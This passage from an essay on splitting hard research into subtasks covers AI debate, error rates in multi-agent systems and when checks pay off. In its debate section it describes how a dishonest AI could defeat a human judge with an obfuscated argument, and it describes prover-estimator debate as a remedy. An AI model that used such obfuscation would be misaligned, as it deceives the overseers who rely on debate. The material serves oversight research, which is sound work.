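The labels also measure agreement among experts, who can all be wrong. In the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. By keeping the pairs with confident labels and large gaps, Baig and colleagues left out many of the hardest cases. However, the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, so both people and models might do better with more time and a chance to look up earlier work.

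A whole research plan is harder to review than a pair of proposals because it contains several projects and a rule for combining their results. *TASTE* did not ask anyone to name a missing project or a shared assumption. In an account quoted in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise as strong on literature review but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the relative importance of technical details. A reviewer that misjudges importance can still list assumptions that appear in several papers, and a person can check each one, but the reviewer's overall verdict that a plan is good deserves much less weight.

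### Can hard research be split at all?

All four checks rest on the assumption that a good split exists. Researchers in factored cognition, the idea of solving hard problems through small, self-contained steps, disagree about how often that is true.

Critics point to ordinary companies, where ten engineers can design a better product than any one of them could, but have to keep explaining their parts to each other. A fault in one component may be easiest to fix by changing another, or by finding out that the customer needs something else. A hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would spend most of it catching up on each other's work. The critics think this happens even when everyone means well, so replacing employees with cooperative AI systems would not solve it.

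They add that factored cognition needs good splits at every level. If a project involves 50 splits, each with a 98% chance of being sound, and the chances are independent, all 50 are sound only 36% of the time. Large hierarchies may also favor persuasive answers over correct ones, because each manager passes up whatever seems convincing and the person at the top sees only what reaches them.

Defenders reply that companies and other groups regularly do things no individual could, largely by dividing the work. They also expect AI systems to have advantages over employees, because copies of one model need not compete for promotion and developers can design a careful way of working once and give it to every copy. A split may be useful even if its parts never fit together. Researchers began the work that led to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements,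 with systems that each had one of the desired properties. Those systems helped them find the final method, although it has no separate parts that correspond to them.

The strongest of these replies depends on the copies being alike. That similarity should make misunderstandings rarer, but it also makes it more likely that all the copies hold the same false belief, as in the example of the ten papers.

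In 2018, Ought tested one form of divided work by having 103 volunteer programmers attempt puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). Each volunteer had ten minutes before passing a shared document and the code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four.

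This result is weak evidence against factored cognition, though critics cite it. The players worked for a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so many puzzles may simply have run out of players. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than solo work, and they did not compare the two rigorously. Players could also read the whole puzzle and all the notes, so the experiment tested quick handovers more than separate subtasks.

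The relay is more informative about what makes a handover work. One participant sometimes received ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spent the entire turn reading. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job they could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The longest chain had 41 players, and none of them found a faulty line of code that remained at the end, even though the website showed whether an answer was right. It did not show which line was wrong, and ten minutes was too short to search a program of that size.

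### Debate and the missing flaw

Debate between AI systems is meant to find the faulty step for a human judge. One system gives an answer and splits its argument into smaller claims. Its opponent challenges the claim that looks weakest, and the first system defends that claim by splitting it further. This repeats until a claim is small enough for the judge to check. If every claim rests on ten others and the debate goes three levels down, the argument has 1,000 claims at the bottom, but the judge has to check only one.

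In the bridge example, one system might argue that the truck can cross because the deck, piers and road are all adequate. Its opponent would attack the unstated assumption that nothing else can make a bridge collapse, and could then tell the judge about the riverbed. The opponent needs to know about rivers to raise this objection, but the judge only needs to understand it.

This works if the honest system can find the flaw. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest system could prevent that with what they called an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that nobody, including the system that wrote it, can find the wrong step.

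For example, suppose N is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest system claims that N is prime. If it were, no number from 2 to the square root of N would divide it. The system splits this range into 1,000 intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no divisor of N. Exactly one of these claims is false. An honest system can use a fast test to show that N is not prime, and so that the argument fails somewhere, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Finding them could take too long to be practical, and an interval picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being the one with the false claim.

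Here the honest system could win by showing the judge the fast test, but it may have no such test for a claim that a new model is safe.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator no longer needs to find the flaw. For the 1,000 intervals, it can give each claim a probability of 99.9%. The prover can't locate the divisor either, so it can't identify which estimate to challenge.

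The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. In earlier versions of debate that split claims repeatedly, a dishonest debater could force an honest one to solve a practically impossible problem.

The main condition is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. The argument about N is not stable, because lowering each of the 1,000 claims from 100% to 99.9% leaves room for exactly one divisor, which is enough to make the conclusion false. An argument that needs only 600 of 1,000 pieces of evidence to be right would hardly be affected. A true claim may have no known stable argument, in which case the proof does not guarantee that an honest prover can win. The proof also covers only what good strategies can achieve, not whether training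 produces systems that use them. A person still has to judge the smallest claims correctly.

That last requirement is hard to meet in alignment research. Bowkis, Irving and colleagues point out that a small claim may be as hard to settle as "how relevant is this experiment to whether the new model is scheming?", a question on which experts disagree. They still consider splitting worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but say it is an open question how often that is true.

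They also conclude that existing methods, including debate, do not handle correlated results satisfactorily. A debate about any one of the ten papers might find nothing wrong, because each is sound. To expose the error, the argument has to state that the papers are independent, so that an opponent can attack that claim. Even then, the judge needs a way to turn "they all rely on one theory" into a number, and in practice nobody will know that the theory has exactly a 20% chance of being false.

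Researchers can still measure how well the checks work by using questions whose answers only the organizers know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts problems that an expert can mark, or research questions whose results appeared after a model's training cutoff. They also propose having one team hide errors in papers and another team look for them with AI help. To test for hidden dependence, the first team could base ten otherwise careful papers on the same false assumption. The organizers would then record whether the reviewers' estimate of the risk stays near 0.1% or rises towards 10%.

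## Which splits should be checked, and how thoroughly?

A large project contains many splits, because solvers often split big subtasks further. If a project has 40 splits, each with an independent 3% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is about 70% (1 − 0.97⁴⁰).

The true rate may be higher than 3%. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates that about one in sixteen assignments from one agent to another goes off-target, based on 1,012 of the labeled runs that Cemri and colleagues released. At that rate, a project with 40 assignments would have a 92% chance of at least one failure. The one-in-sixteen estimate includes sound assignments that the receiving agent ignored, so it doesn't measure bad splits alone. The paper also warns that the estimate may be too high, because runs that go wrong tend to produce more handoffs.

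Assuming that splits fail independently is a simplification too. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software engineering agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step but 40.4% after a wrong one. If splits followed the same pattern, the chance of at least one bad split would still be 70%, but the expected number of bad splits would rise from 1.2 to 1.9. In *seqBench*'s reasoning tests (2025), models were also much more likely to make an error at an early step, such as the fifth, when the problem had 80 steps than when it had 20. An error rate measured on small projects may therefore be too low for large ones.

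### How errors grow in different teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the system joined the agents' results without comparing them. In decentralized teams, the agents debated with one another. Centralized teams had a coordinator who assigned work and checked the results, and hybrid teams added some direct contact between the other agents. The study tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, giving each structure the same total token budget.

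| Structure | Error growth | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |

Error growth is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the records of the runs. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and a single agent on 53%, so the 17-fold error growth doesn't mean that the teams failed 17 times as often. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error growth did not significantly predict success.

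The low figure for centralized teams suggests that a coordinator's checks help contain solvers' mistakes. But the coordinator also writes the split, so it may overlook its own omissions, and the study did not count bad splits. A coordinator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found in its experiments that an error spread faster through a central hub than among agents who talked to one another directly, though it eventually reached nearly every agent in both cases.

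The kind of task mattered more than the team's structure. In financial analysis, where agents can study regulation, company filings and operations separately, centralized teams scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. To craft a wall, for example, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting, though a single agent could do all of this in three turns.

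Often the cheapest way to avoid a bad split is not to split. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that a single agent could efficiently handle 77 of their 166 workplace tasks, and found that unnecessary delegation only added cost. Extra splits can be expensive even when they help. In Hi-Q, three splits cost 2.6 times as much as one for a small gain.

### Where an error costs most

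Suppose a project has four levels of splits, and each split divides a task into three. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 splits, with 81 subtasks at the bottom. A bad first split can spoil all 81 subtasks, while a bad split at the lowest level spoils three. Because the lowest level has 27 times as many splits, both levels spoil the same number of subtasks on average. But covering the lowest level takes 27 checks, compared with one for the first split.

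Records of failed runs also suggest that serious errors tend to start early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an LLM trace the causes of 95 failures. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the failure typically took another 67% of the run's length to become visible. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of agents' first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, since many later errors were faulty actions that followed from earlier ones.

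An error in the first split may still do little harm, because Lean may reject it within seconds or it may only add a needless part. An error near the bottom can do serious harm if the answer depends on every part, as when one overlooked axle limit leads the town to send a truck that cracks the deck. It can also lead to something irreversible, such as deleting backups too early, an example given by Wang, Bai and colleagues. *Maestro Order* (2026), a design for coordinating agents, therefore assigns more checking to parts that many others depend on and to those on the critical path, the chain of work that determines when the project finishes.

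### When a check pays

Let p be the chance that a split is bad, d the share of bad splits that a check detects, and L the loss avoided by catching one. Let c be the cost of the check, f the share of sound splits that it wrongly rejects, and r the cost of a needless re-split. The check is worth making if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × r

Suppose a split has a 10% chance of being bad, and a check catches 60% of bad splits but wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones. Catching a bad split saves 100 units of work, running the check takes 2, and each needless re-split takes 10. On average, the check saves 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6 units and uses 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 3.8, so it is worthwhile.

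If only 3% of splits are bad, the benefit falls to 1.8 and the cost rises slightly to 3.9. The check is then worthwhile only if catching a bad split saves more than about 219. Suppose each spoiled subtask at the bottom of the 40-split project costs 10.

| Level | Number of splits | Loss from one bad split | Expected benefit of one check | Worth a cost of 3.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 810 | 14.6 | Yes |
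| 2 | 3 | 270 | 4.9 | Yes |
| 3 | 9 | 90 | 1.6 | No |
| 4 | 27 | 30 | 0.5 | No |

The project should use this check on four of its 40 splits. A program that compares units takes almost no effort to run and rarely raises a false alarm, so the project can use it on all 40. L also depends on timing, because catching a bad split after the solvers have finished may prevent a collapse but can't recover the time they spent.

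The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived a similar rule for factories, and Papadakis compared it with manufacturing practice. Under Deming's rule, which assumes a stable production process, a factory inspects either every item or none, depending on the costs. Splits vary much more than factory parts, so a team may reasonably check some and not others. The team may also check a random sample to estimate p, even at levels where routine checks would not be worthwhile.

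The best check can depend on how much a false alarm costs. In their experiments with database queries, Zhang and colleagues also tested a method in which an LLM invented a small database with a known answer and ran the query on it. This caught 77% of wrong queries but rejected 53% of correct ones. Their block-by-block review caught 40% of wrong queries and rejected 13% of correct ones. Suppose 10% of queries are wrong, catching one saves $100, and the checks are free. If a false alarm costs $10, running the query gains about $2.90 per query on average, and the block review gains about $2.80. If a false alarm costs $20, running the query loses about $1.80 on average, while the block review still gains about $1.70.

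### Which check catches which error

In the table, E marks an entry that rests mainly on experiments and A one that rests mainly on argument.

| Split error | Recomposition check | Independent re-split | Whole-problem review | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Good in formal mathematics, where Lean rejects lemmas that don't imply the goal (E) | Good, because several teams find more faults than one, though they share blind spots (E) | Poor if the reviewer starts from the existing list, which looks complete (E) | Poor, because nobody is working on the missing part (A) |
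| Distortion | Fair, if the checker compares the result with the original wording (A) | Fair, because the second splitter may keep the lost condition (A) | Good, because the lost condition is in the original question (A) | Poor, because a distorted assignment often makes sense on its own (E) |
| Interface mismatch | Good, because the checker can compare units and definitions on both sides (A) | Poor, because a different split has different interfaces (A) | Fair, because someone reading the whole can see steps that don't fit together (E) | Poor, because each solver sees only one side (A) |
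| Hidden dependence | Good, if each result lists its sources and assumptions (A) | Poor, if the second splitter is a similar model with similar errors (E) | Fair, if the reviewer asks what the parts share (A) | Poor, because a solver can't see what the others relied on (A) |
| Unsolvable subtask | Good in formal mathematics, where random tests expose false lemmas (E) | Poor, because the new split may simply avoid the subtask (A) | Fair, if the reviewer knows, for example, that a record doesn't exist (A) | Good for some models, if they have a way to ask for help (E) |

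Even the entries marked E often rest on related tasks, such as finding faults in requirements documents or judging finished queries. No published experiment appears to have tested all four checks on the same set of bad splits. Xu and Tai removed components of Meta-Agent one at a time, but this did not compare the four checks.

Wang, Wen and colleagues come closest to a broad comparison of safeguards. From the records of failed runs, their LLM annotator estimated that an independent judge who read the evidence could have reached 74% of the faults, a clear statement of the task's goals and limits at the start 67%, human review 33%, and tests 21%. These are one model's judgments, and nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. There is also more direct support for an independent judge, because in 68 of the 95 runs the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and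 the agents acted on it in only seven.

### Why detection rates can't simply be multiplied

Two checks that each miss 40% of bad splits will together miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if their misses are independent. If they miss the same 40%, the second check catches no additional bad splits.

A shared misreading of the question can get past every check. Suppose the town asks about a "60-tonne truck" and means one that carries 60 tonnes, which would weigh about 90 tonnes when loaded. If Ana, Ben, Clara and whoever compares the final answer with the request all take 60 tonnes to be the total weight, they will all approve an answer about the wrong truck. To catch the mistake, someone would have to ask the town what it meant. Three checks by one language model carry the same risk.

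*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) showed that the results of Eckhardt and Lee, and of Littlewood and Miller, also apply to checks. Repeating one method generally does worse than independence predicts, while combining two different methods can do better than independence predicts.

They illustrated this with students who looked for planted faults in railway-signaling programs, either by reading the code or by testing it. In one program, a reader missed 44% of the faults on average and a tester missed 49%. From the results for each fault, the researchers calculated that two readers would miss 25%, two testers 33%, and one of each 18%. If the reader's and tester's misses were independent, the mixed pair would miss 22%. Readers missed one fault 15% of the time, while testers missed it 94% of the time. For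 another fault, the figures were 81% and 28%. In the other program, the mixed pair did about as well as it would if misses were independent.

The reviews of database queries overlapped more. Zhang and colleagues' block review caught 40% of all wrong queries but only 27% of those that a review of the whole query had missed. Together, the two reviews caught 110 of the 243 wrong queries, but would have caught about 134 if they were independent. In another method, an LLM translated the query back into an English question and compared that with the original. This method caught only 43 wrong queries by itself, while the whole-query review caught 61. But it caught 14 that the block review had missed, and the whole-query review caught 13. A weaker check can therefore add just as much to an existing review if it works differently.

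A second check also has fewer bad splits to find. In the example with a 10% chance of a bad split, that chance falls to 5.3% once a split passes the first check. A second check with the same costs and error rates would have an expected benefit of 3.2 and a cost of 3.9, so it wouldn't be worth doing even if its misses were independent of the first check's. If it detected only 30% of the remaining bad splits, the benefit would be 1.6.

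### Cheap checks first

If a quick check finds an error after a slow one, someone has to repeat the slow check on the corrected split. Suppose the quick check takes 1 minute and the slow one takes 20, and in 10% of splits the quick check finds an error that the slow one would have missed. Running the quick check first then saves an average of 2 minutes per split.

A pilot gives some support for this order, though it had only 47 runs, on five questions, with a small model. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) used ordinary program code to check an agent's work and called an LLM judge only for work that passed. The code made eight of the nine corrections at no extra cost. Adding a planner made the results worse, perhaps because the pilot had no check on the plan.

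For the bridge, the order would be:

1. Run automatic checks. A program rejects any request for a strength figure that doesn't say whether the figure is per axle or in total, which prevents the interface mismatch. It also searches for the load-test record and finds none, which exposes the unsolvable subtask.
2. Ask solvers for objections before they start. The town sends each of them the original question along with the assignment. The pier engineer asks whether her figure should be for flood season, which exposes the distortion. This takes a few minutes per person.
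3. Have someone review the whole problem. Clara lists what the answer needs before she reads Ana's split, and finds that it omits the foundations. She also asks which sources the parts share and learns that the deck and pier estimates both rest on one old drawing.
4. Commission an independent re-split if the stakes justify it. Suppose that after Clara's review there is still a 2% chance of a bad split, and that Ben would catch 30% of the remaining errors. His work costs $2,000, and he has a 10% chance of causing $3,000 of needless rework if the split is sound. Hiring him pays if a bad split would cost more than about $380,000, as a collapsed bridge easily could. The town asks him to start from the river's flood records.
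5. Check the combined results. This has to come last because it needs the solvers' figures, but the town shouldn't skip it. When Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, had an LLM grade how well models coordinate other agents, the models scored lower on combining results than on dividing or assigning work. Here, the checker compares the truck's 14-tonne rear axle with the deck's 12-tonne limit and rejects the crossing.
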